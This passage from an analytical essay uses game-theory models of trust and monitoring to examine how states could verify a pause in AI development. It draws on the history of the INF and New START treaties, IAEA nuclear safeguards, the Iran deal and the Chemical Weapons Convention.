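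The amount of monitoring required also grows during the pause, because both countries keep acquiring computing power and a secret project that starts later can catch up with the leader faster. In Gan's example, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. Inspectors have less time to find the project, so they have to look harder. After 18.9 months, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, that point would come after 31.8 months. These figures depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, but the problem would affect any pause during which computing power kept growing.

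How much time is needed depends on how quickly cheating could become decisive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that an agreement relying on near-real-time checks would become unstable only if a state could complete a decisive breakout extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. Occasional inspections would give a state much more time to cheat undetected.

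The threatened response must also be credible. A country that discovers a breakout must actually prefer restarting its own development to staying paused. In Gan's main example it does, since an open race is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But in another of Gan's scenarios, a race would have an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait than respond, so no amount of monitoring can deter its rival until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. This is a problem for the argument, because parties that fear a race more also want an agreement more, but their threat to resume the race may be harder to believe.

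### How much trust a stag hunt needs

So far the parties have known what kind of rival they face. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled what happens when they do not. In his model, a partner may be benign and prefer to return cooperation, as in a stag hunt, or hostile and prefer to exploit it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Kydd defined trust as the probability that the partner is benign. This is trust in the partner's goals, but only in whether it prefers to return cooperation or exploit it.

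Suppose A is benign and thinks that B is benign with probability *p*. A expects a benign B to slow down and a hostile B to race. A's four possible results are:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | *R* | *S* |
| A races | *T* | *P* |

*P* is what A gets when both race, and *S* is what it gets when it slows down alone. Slowing is worth *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* to A, and racing is worth *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. Slowing is at least as good when *p*(*R* − *T*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*), or

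*p* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)).

With the values from the earlier stag hunt (*R* = 4, *T* = 3, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0), the threshold is again 2/3, or about 0.67. Now suppose inspections let A discover B's cheating after a few weeks instead of a year, so that A resumes its own work and ends up only slightly behind. If this raises *S* from 0 to 1.5, the threshold falls to 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, and A can cooperate even with a partner that it thinks is probably hostile.

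Early warning lowers the trust that A needs, but removes the need completely only if *S* equals *P*, so that B's cheating leaves A no worse off than if both had raced from the start. If cheating leaves A even slightly worse off, A still needs some trust. With *S* = 1.9, the threshold is 9 per cent, so A should still refuse if it puts the chance that B is benign at 5 per cent.

Checks can also deter a hostile B, and then *p* should be the chance that B complies for any reason. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is benign, and a 50 per cent chance that inspections would deter a hostile B. The probability that B complies is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. This is just below the threshold of 0.67, but well above 0.33 if early warning has lowered the threshold to that level. In its purest form, the argument from checking is that if A were certain that inspections would deter even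 a hostile B, it would not need to believe that B was benign. But, as with the deposit, such certainty depends on knowing what B wants and fears.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a stag hunt. It concludes that verification could be far from perfect, because the required probability is always below 1 and falls as the race becomes worse for both sides. The formula supports this. If a mutual race were worth 0.5 to A instead of 2, with *S* still 0, the threshold would fall to 0.33 without any early warning. But B also has to see the danger, because a rival that thinks it can win safely is hostile in Kydd's sense, however dangerous the race really is.

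### Testing Kydd's model

A partner's conduct may reveal whether it is benign. Kydd's central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Kydd applied this to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In a later book, he argued that benign states can find a way to cooperate however little they trust each other at first.

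The model has two rounds, usually with less at stake in the first. If the first round matters very little, hostile players cooperate too, to deceive their partners and exploit them later. If it matters too much, benign players are afraid to cooperate. Between these extremes, benign players can risk cooperating but hostile players would lose too much by it, so cooperation is good evidence of benign intentions. This complicates the advice to begin with tiny steps, because a government that shares a trivial incident report loses almost nothing and so reveals little about its intentions.

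Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. A computer paired the players at random and assigned each a type, which determined the payoffs in the second round:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Benign player cooperates | $1.00 | $0 |
| Benign player defects | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| Hostile player cooperates | $0.67 | $0 |
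| Hostile player defects | $1.00 | $0.33 |

First-round payoffs were between 0.2 and 2 times as large. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. After the first round, they saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a bonus of 50 cents and then played the second round.

With these payoffs, a hostile player who cooperates in the first round gives up 33 cents per unit of first-round stakes, but may gain 67 cents per unit of second-round stakes by exploiting a benign partner. If only one partner in three is benign, the average gain is about 22 cents per unit, so the deception should be unprofitable when the first-round stakes are more than two thirds of the second-round stakes.

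The players broadly behaved as Kydd's model predicts. Hostile players cooperated less as the first-round stakes rose. Benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes but nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

However, benign pairs cooperated much less often than the model predicts. Under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust, it predicts that all of them will cooperate in the second round. Across all levels of trust, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40 per cent. When initial trust was low, between 60 and 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes, which counts against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust need not matter.

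In the high-trust games, a benign player had a two in three chance of a benign partner. Kydd's formula gives a threshold of one half for the second-round payoffs, so such a player should cooperate without further evidence. Yet both players cooperated in at most 54 per cent of benign pairs. Individual players cooperated more often, since a pair counts only if both cooperate, but many earned less than they could have because they were too suspicious. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in the first round earned benign players an expected 91 cents and defecting only 65 cents. Across all the conditions in which a rational benign player would have cooperated in the first round, players defected 43.4 per cent of the time.

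Yoder and Haynes attribute much of this to worst-case thinking among some of the players. Those who defected when they should have cooperated guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. The students had an easier task than any government, because they knew the payoffs and the odds and saw their partner's first move with certainty, though experienced officials might calculate better. If governments are similarly suspicious, they will want more evidence than the formula requires.

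The game had no inspections, and a benign player who cooperated alone in the second round always got nothing. Early warning might have reduced that loss and made the suspicious players more willing to cooperate, but Yoder and Haynes did not test this.

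## US-Soviet and US-Russian missile treaties: did verification replace trust or depend on it?

Yoder and Haynes left inspections out of their experiment, but the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) inspected each other's missile sites for most of the period from 1988 to 2020, under three treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) and New START, signed in 2010, limited the longer-range nuclear weapons that the two countries could use to strike each other's territory.

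These treaties are the best-known evidence that verification can take the place of trust. But some scholars argue that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev let in American inspectors under the INF Treaty only because he had come to trust President Ronald Reagan.

### How the two sides checked each other

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors because it regarded inspection as spying. The arms control agreements of the 1970s therefore relied on national technical means, the satellites and sensors a state uses to watch another state without entering it. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a large radar but cannot see inside a factory or count the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

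Under INF, the two sides first exchanged lists of their missiles and the places where they kept or made them. According to the State Department (2001), the United States declared 31 facilities and the Soviet Union 133. Inspectors visited all of them in the summer of 1988 to check the lists. Other teams watched as each country cut up, burned, blew up or launched its missiles. By the end of May 1991, the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

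Each side could also visit declared sites at short notice, 20 times a year at first, then 15 and finally 10, for a total of 185 visits over 13 years. The United States carried out 851 inspections of all types, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540.

The strictest checks took place at the gates of two factories, one at Votkinsk in Russia and the other at Magna in Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, one of the most modern of the banned Soviet missiles, and it still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that INF allowed. The two were similar enough that an SS-20 might have left the factory inside an SS-25 canister. An official history, *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, explains how up to 30 resident Americans guarded against this without entering the plant:

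1. They stopped every railway car that was big and heavy enough to carry a banned missile, and weighed and measured it.
2. They used an imaging machine to find the length and diameter of the missile inside its canister. An SS-20 had two stages and an SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres.
3. Eight times a year, they picked a missile at random and looked at it with the canister open.

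The openings alone could not reliably have caught a lone SS-20. If the factory shipped 80 missiles a year (an invented figure) and one was an SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If ten of the 80 were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67 per cent. In the 1970s, American officials considered verification adequate if it could detect violations big enough to matter militarily. The Reagan administration wanted to detect smaller ones too, which is partly why it pressed for inspections.

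INF still had a gap, because neither side could demand to inspect an undeclared site. If the Soviet Union had hidden some SS-20s in a warehouse, the Americans would have had to find them with satellites or spies. The total ban helped, because one photograph of an SS-20 after 1991 would have been evidence of a violation, without anyone having to count the missiles.

START I and New START let both sides keep many weapons, so inspectors had to count them. START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each launcher, and the two sides counted the launchers. New START limited deployed warheads and let inspectors check them, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. The two countries updated a shared database every six months and notified each other when they moved launchers. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year. In the treaty's first ten years, according to the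 Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*, they made 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications, almost six a day.

These methods worked best together. When one side reported moving a missile to a certain base, inspectors knew what they should find there, and a satellite could photograph the same base on another day. Some chance of undetected cheating, called residual uncertainty, was unavoidable even after all agreed checks. The physicist Allan Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, recounts that US senators worried about secret production and undeclared mobile missiles before they approved START I. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, told them that the risk of a militarily significant violation was low enough to accept.

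Official forecasts of the cost to the United States were mostly too high. The table compares forecasts from the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) with later figures that Krass collected or estimated.

| | 1990 forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| INF short-notice inspections of Soviet bases, per year | $1–2 million | $0.75 million |
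| INF resident inspectors at both factories, per year | $30–50 million | $12.4 million |
| All INF monitoring over 13 years | $641–1,216 million | $490 million |
| START I recurring costs, per year | $100–390 million | $50–100 million (still a forecast) |

Destroying the American INF missiles cost another $128 million. The figures leave out satellites, which the United States wanted anyway, and most of the military inspectors' pay. Even so, INF probably saved money. Congress's auditors estimated that the United States saved $459 million in the first two years by not keeping the missiles, nearly as much as 13 years of monitoring cost. Krass doubted only that the resident inspectors were worth the expense. START I's negotiators had expected four or five sites with resident inspectors in each country, but they settled for one.

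### "Trust, but verify"

When Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, he quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". He treated trust and verification as separate things that the treaty combined. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) contrasts two other views, one that verification replaces trust and the other that it depends on trust.

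During the Cold War, American officials usually saw verification as a substitute for trust. They assumed that Soviet leaders would sign a treaty intending to cheat, or might decide to cheat later, and they wanted to be able to catch them. In 2015, Secretary of State John Kerry defended the Iran nuclear deal in similar terms, saying that not a single sentence of it depended on "promises or trust". The INF Treaty fits this view fairly well. *A Status Report on INF Inspections* says that the American side insisted on resident inspectors, and countries that trusted each other would have had little reason to put an imaging machine at a factory gate.

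But checking can replace trust only for people who are prepared to believe the results. Wheeler and colleagues describe officials in Reagan's first administration who took apparent Soviet compliance as a cover for hidden cheating. Anyone who starts out certain that the other side is cheating will see a clean inspection as a sign of better concealment and ask for more inspections, so no evidence can change their mind.

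The view that verification replaced trust also better explains why the Americans demanded inspections than why the Soviets agreed to them. Admitting inspectors is risky, and for decades Soviet leaders had refused to take that risk.

### Why Gorbachev let the inspectors in

Wheeler and colleagues think that Gorbachev's opinion of Reagan was decisive. They consider the main sign of trust to be a leader's willingness to become vulnerable to another leader, who might have hostile intentions or might mean well but be unable to keep a promise.

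Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985, where they pledged that neither side would seek military superiority. In 1986, Gorbachev told his negotiators at the Stockholm conference on military activities in Europe to accept on-site inspections. The General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB opposed this. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, repeatedly accused the Soviet ambassador at the talks, Oleg Grinevsky, of treason for supporting inspections.

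Reagan and Gorbachev met again that October in Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons. They failed because Reagan would not give up his planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. But Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev later wrote that Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in his inner circle as he had before Reykjavik.

Three Soviet concessions in 1987 made the INF Treaty possible. In February, Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles depend on limits to the US missile shield. In June, the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of missile factories and storage sites, and in July, Gorbachev offered to scrap the missiles in Asia as well as Europe. The United States made no equivalent concessions.

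Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev would not have taken these risks if he had expected Reagan to exploit them. He also had to worry that Reagan could not deliver, because the Republicans had lost the Senate and the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the president. If the talks had collapsed, Soviet hardliners would have blamed Gorbachev for giving so much away.

The Americans gave little in return, but they did not take advantage. Abraham Sofaer, then the State Department's legal adviser, recalled three rules the administration followed. It would not try to overthrow the Soviet system, it would keep negotiating on arms despite other disputes, and it would not gloat publicly when the Soviets did something it wanted. Sofaer thought this restraint was the basis of Gorbachev's trust.

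In *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, the historian Bernd Greiner agrees that the missiles would have stayed in Europe if the two leaders had not come to trust each other. But he cites Wheeler and colleagues on this point, so the two accounts are not independent.

The evidence is also less clear than the argument. Much of it comes from memoirs written after the outcome was known. In his memoir, Gorbachev calls an April 1987 meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz a "milestone" and praises Shultz's wish for dialogue. At the time, he told the Politburo that Shultz was too close to the military-industrial complex, and the record of the meeting shows him accusing the Americans of "extortion". Wheeler and colleagues report both versions. The second is a problem for their argument, because two of the three concessions came after that meeting. Perhaps Gorbachev trusted Reagan more than Shultz,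 or exaggerated his annoyance to satisfy the hardliners.

The timing of the Stockholm decision also fits poorly with the idea that verification depended on trust. Gorbachev accepted inspections there before Reykjavik, after Reagan had disappointed him by rejecting his plan for worldwide nuclear disarmament. Wheeler and colleagues leave open whether he would have accepted them without the Geneva meeting.

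### Money, deterrence and costly signals

A simpler explanation is that the Soviet Union could not afford the arms race, so any leader would have had to make concessions. Wheeler and colleagues accept that Gorbachev could hardly have won support for his policy if the economy had been healthy. But they argue that his closest rivals for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would most likely have been more confrontational under the same pressure.

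This is good evidence that Gorbachev mattered, but not that his trust in Reagan did. He and his advisers had already concluded that neither superpower could be secure unless both were, so he might have wanted the INF Treaty even with a president he trusted less.

Kydd's account of costly signals mostly concerns how the INF treaty helped Washington to trust Moscow, rather than the reverse. He regards the treaty as the first important costly signal that Soviet intentions had changed. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, which a government planning to intimidate Western Europe would have been reluctant to do. Krass similarly thought the inspections were valuable mainly for political reasons, because by accepting them the Soviet Union showed that it wanted to cooperate. He added that inspections are "most useful precisely when they are least needed",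 since a government that means to cheat will try to keep inspectors out.

American officials had other evidence. In 1986 Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile, and Shultz later wrote that this impressed some of Gorbachev's severest critics.

Kydd's model is compatible with that of Wheeler and colleagues, but it requires less trust from Gorbachev. A benign state can send a costly signal without much trust if it can survive being wrong, and several scholars, including Kydd, have argued that the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear weapons gave it a wide margin of safety. Wheeler and colleagues reply that vulnerability depends on how leaders see it, and that the Soviet military certainly felt exposed. But Gorbachev made the decision, and Chernyaev wrote that he was motivated partly by a belief that nobody would attack the Soviet Union. Gorbachev might have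 believed this because he trusted Reagan, or because attacking a nuclear power would be suicidal. The second reason would be assurance, or what Greiner calls "negative trust", the expectation that rivals will hold back out of self-interest.

The political scientists Vincent Keating and Jan Ruzicka, whom Wheeler and colleagues quote, raise a different objection. They argue that trust removes people's sense of risk, so those who trust each other feel little or no vulnerability, and a leader who knowingly accepts a danger is not showing trust. By the standard in the subtitle of their 2014 article, "No Need to Hedge", INF, with its hundreds of inspections, looks like a treaty between countries that did not trust each other. Wheeler and colleagues answer that this view of trust may fit old allies such as Britain and the United States, but that in a new relationship a leader can see the danger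 clearly and still not be troubled by it.

That seems to describe correctly how trust can begin. But it leaves a problem that also arose in the coin game, where players might have entrusted their coins out of faith in a partner's goodwill or out of calculation. If accepting vulnerability is the test of trust, Gorbachev's concessions show by definition that he trusted Reagan, so his trust cannot also explain them. Determining whether trust led to the concessions requires evidence of what he believed, and the evidence from 1987 is mixed.

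Wheeler and colleagues think that even with trust between the leaders, neither could have won over the doubters in his own government without strict verification. Senators and generals who had not been at Reykjavik had no reason to share Reagan's and Gorbachev's feelings about each other, but they could read inspection reports. So the INF Treaty probably required Gorbachev to have some confidence that the Americans would not exploit his openness, whether because he trusted Reagan's character or because Soviet missiles deterred them. It also required verification to satisfy everyone else.

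### How the treaties ended

Inspections continued after the leaders who began them left office, which suggests that verification did not depend on a personal bond between them. Under New START, inspections went on while relations grew steadily worse, even after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The treaty allowed the two countries 36 inspections a year between them, and they had made 328 in just over nine years when the COVID-19 pandemic halted visits in the spring of 2020, almost their entire quota. An inspection routine can evidently outlast the trust that helped to start it, as long as both governments still want it.

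Failure to detect violations was not the main problem when the treaties broke down. The Congressional Budget Office had noticed the same pattern in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when American intelligence spotted several suspicious Soviet projects, including a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, but the Soviet Union was mostly unwilling to change what it was doing.

The INF Treaty ended over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty's ban had no end date, but inspections had stopped in May 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said publicly that Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so each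 kind of test could appear to comply on its own. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Coats did not publish the underlying intelligence.

American officials began telling Russia in 2013 that they suspected it of violating the INF Treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* records that the United States first accused Russia publicly in July 2014 and repeated the charge in each of the next four years. Russia denied it throughout and made accusations of its own, including that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Until late 2017, the United States did not release the Russian name of the missile it said broke the treaty, so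 outsiders had very little evidence for judging who was right.

Continued inspections might have helped settle the argument but would not necessarily have stopped the missile. By late 2018, the United States was reporting that Russia had deployed several battalions of it. The United States responded by withdrawing from the INF Treaty in 2019, which freed Russia to deploy such missiles openly.

The earlier threshold for deterring a cheat, (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *L*), helps explain why detection was not enough. If a government would rather be caught (*L*) than comply (*R*), the threshold is above 1, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. With *T* = 6, *R* = 4 and *L* = 5, the threshold is 2. Russia may have valued the missile more than the treaty by then. If so, the United States needed a harsher response rather than better sensors.

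New START broke down publicly. Russia refused to let inspections resume after the pandemic pause, which the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) lists as a violation dating from 2022. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, blaming Western support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending notifications by the following month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

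The United States responded by withholding its own data, notifications and missile test measurements and by suspending Russian inspections. The State Department (2023) said it would reverse these measures if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia did not.

Both governments said they would still keep to the treaty's limits, including 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia had declared 1,474 in March 2022. But neither country's inspectors had counted the warheads on the other's missiles since the spring of 2020, and in 2023 the two sides also stopped exchanging the treaty's data and notifications. Each could still watch the other's silos and submarine bases by satellite, but it relied largely on intelligence and the other's word for how many warheads each missile carried.

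Russia announced its suspension, so detection did not fail. The suspension does not prove that Russia wanted more warheads, because its stated position was that it accepted the limits but not the inspections. The first assumption to fail was that both sides would find inspections acceptable. It soon became doubtful, too, that Russia still wanted an agreement on limits. In 2023 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, offered talks "without preconditions" on a framework to follow New START, and Russia reportedly declined that December, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

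## Nuclear, chemical and biological treaties with many members

New START had two parties, and each could respond to a breach by deploying more missiles. When a treaty covers nearly every state, however, few members could afford to inspect all the others, and many could do little to punish a violation. Members of the main nuclear and chemical treaties therefore rely on international inspectors, though members of the biological treaty have never agreed to have any.

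The nuclear inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Most of the states they check belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which every member except the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has only a small support office in Geneva.

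| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| States covered | 192 | 193 | nearly 190 |
| Staff | over 275 inspectors, almost 850 staff in all | about 500, including inspectors | a few officials, no inspectors |
| Inspections a year | 3,136 (2023) | about 240 at chemical plants (2019) | none |
| Yearly budget | €171.4 million for verification (2026) | roughly €80 million (2023) | nothing for inspections |

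The number of states under nuclear safeguards comes from Madden (*Viewpoint*), and the OPCW's membership comes from Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The other nuclear figures come from the IAEA's publications.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The IAEA compares nuclear material accounting to the audit of a bank. It works roughly like this:

1. A state reports how much uranium and plutonium each of its facilities holds, and what goes in and out.
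2. Inspectors compare these reports with the facility's own records.
3. They count, weigh and measure the material itself, and send some samples to laboratories.
4. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved it.

The amount missing is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left, so if inspectors find 515 kg, 5 kg is missing. This might be due to theft or measurement error. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kg of plutonium. In a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, an error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at large plants therefore depend heavily on seals and cameras as well as these calculations.

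Iraq exposed a bigger weakness, that inspectors could check all the material a country declared and still miss a secret programme. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they accounted for the declared reactor fuel. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had secretly worked on several methods of enriching uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not entered. The earlier inspectors' records had balanced because the secret programme mostly used material and equipment that Iraq had never declared.

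The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. A state that accepts it must also report on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can wipe dust from surfaces and test it for traces of uranium or plutonium, which are hard to remove completely. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had found uranium particles on such visits to three undeclared sites in Iran.

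Because the protocol is optional, the gap that Iraq exploited has only partly closed. On 30 June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Even with the protocol, ruling out hidden activities can take years. For 2025, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states, while its evaluations of 63 others with the protocol continued (EU, 2026). For 31 states without the protocol, the IAEA could conclude for 2024 only that their declared material remained in peaceful use. Many of these states have little nuclear industry, so the danger is smaller than the figures suggest, but the figures show that confirming a state is hiding nothing is much harder than accounting for the material it has declared.

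The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to obtain bomb material by each possible route, and gives shorter routes more attention. It classes a route as "near term" if it would take two years or less. AI inspectors might have only months, as in Gan's example of a pause.

Money also limits the work of the IAEA's inspectors, who spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) kept the regular budget at €442.1 million for 2026, the same as in 2025, although the IAEA expected prices to rise by 3.8 per cent a year. The G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, pointed out that the draft for 2027 again made no allowance for higher prices. If the forecast is right, the budget will buy about 7 per cent less in 2027 than in 2025. Some members also pay late. The EU put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what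 members had to pay for 2025. Almost all states would like their neighbours to stay free of nuclear weapons, but evidently not all are willing to pay for more inspections.

### The Iran deal and its collapse

In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran had been building secret nuclear facilities. The IAEA found Iran in breach of its obligations and referred it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Iran agreed to cap its enrichment at 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent typical of weapons, to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and to apply the Additional Protocol. The other parties agreed to lift sanctions.

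The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Trump administration objected that the deal restricted Iran's nuclear programme too little and did not address its ballistic missiles or its part in regional conflicts. Some critics also suspected that Iran could do secret nuclear work despite the inspections, and better checks might have reassured them. But measuring uranium could not resolve the complaints about missiles and regional conflicts, because Iran had never promised to change its conduct in those areas. The American government had come to think the deal was worse than none, largely because it distrusted Iran's goals, and proof of Iran's compliance did not change that.

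Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them as American sanctions intensified. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent by 13 June 2025, of which the IAEA had verified 432.9 kg. As a rule of thumb, the IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. At 60 per cent, the stock contained about 265 kg of it, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

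On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, a separate and permanent obligation under the NPT. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

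Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled the arrangement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution demanding information. By then, according to the *U.S. Statement* (2025), the earlier Security Council resolutions were back in effect, which Iran disputes. American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more. The next inspection took place on 1–3 June, at the Bushehr nuclear power station.

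Little had changed by November 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Bushehr was the only place in Iran the IAEA had inspected in the previous quarter. Nobody outside Iran could account for the highly enriched uranium. Inspectors had still not seen the Isfahan plant or learned exactly where it was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Earlier in the year, the IAEA had seen in commercial satellite images that vehicles regularly used the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

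The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said inspectors had long been ready to return. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Damage to the buildings does not fully explain the lack of access, because in the months before the June report Iran also gave no access to ten facilities away from Bushehr that the 2025 bombing had left untouched. Iran may have feared further attacks or wanted to hide something. The IAEA has said it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, but it has not found that Iran did so.

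Inspectors can find evidence of cheating without stopping it, as happened in North Korea. In 1992, their samples indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. After more than a decade of crises and negotiations, North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA can only report violations to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. A government planning to cheat therefore has to estimate both its chance of being caught and the chance that other governments would agree on a response, and it may think the second is lower.

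### Destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons, and it has been very successful by one measure, the destruction of declared stocks. Eight members declared some 72,000 tonnes, and OPCW inspectors verified that all of it was destroyed. Russia, which had the largest stock, finished in 2017. The United States finished last, in July 2023, 11 years after the Convention's final deadline. It was late because burning or neutralising old munitions safely was slow and unpopular with people who lived nearby. Other members could see the reasons for themselves and mostly tolerated the delay.

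The word "declared" matters here as much as it did in Iraq. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia announced that it had destroyed its last chemical weapons, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW confirmed which chemical it was. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement.

Unlike the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq before 1991, the OPCW has a strong tool for finding undeclared weapons. Any member can request a challenge inspection of another member, which has no right to refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a request. Yet no government requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. An accuser would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and might soon face a request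 in return. The power may still deter some cheats, but governments probably do not fear it much after decades of disuse.

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States had threatened to bomb Syria in response, and Russia helped arrange disarmament as an alternative. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried the most dangerous of them out of the country by the following summer. Achieving this during a civil war, with a government that hardly anyone trusted, is good evidence that threats and inspectors can produce results without goodwill.

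But Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW experts kept finding gaps and inconsistencies, and Syria amended it repeatedly. Investigators from the OPCW and the UN concluded that Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons, including sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed an extension of their joint investigation. OPCW members, who have no vetoes, set up a new team to identify those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. Losing that vote probably mattered little to a government fighting for its survival. After that government fell in December 2024, the new authorities, who did not want to keep the weapons, cooperated more fully and invited the OPCW back to look for what remained.

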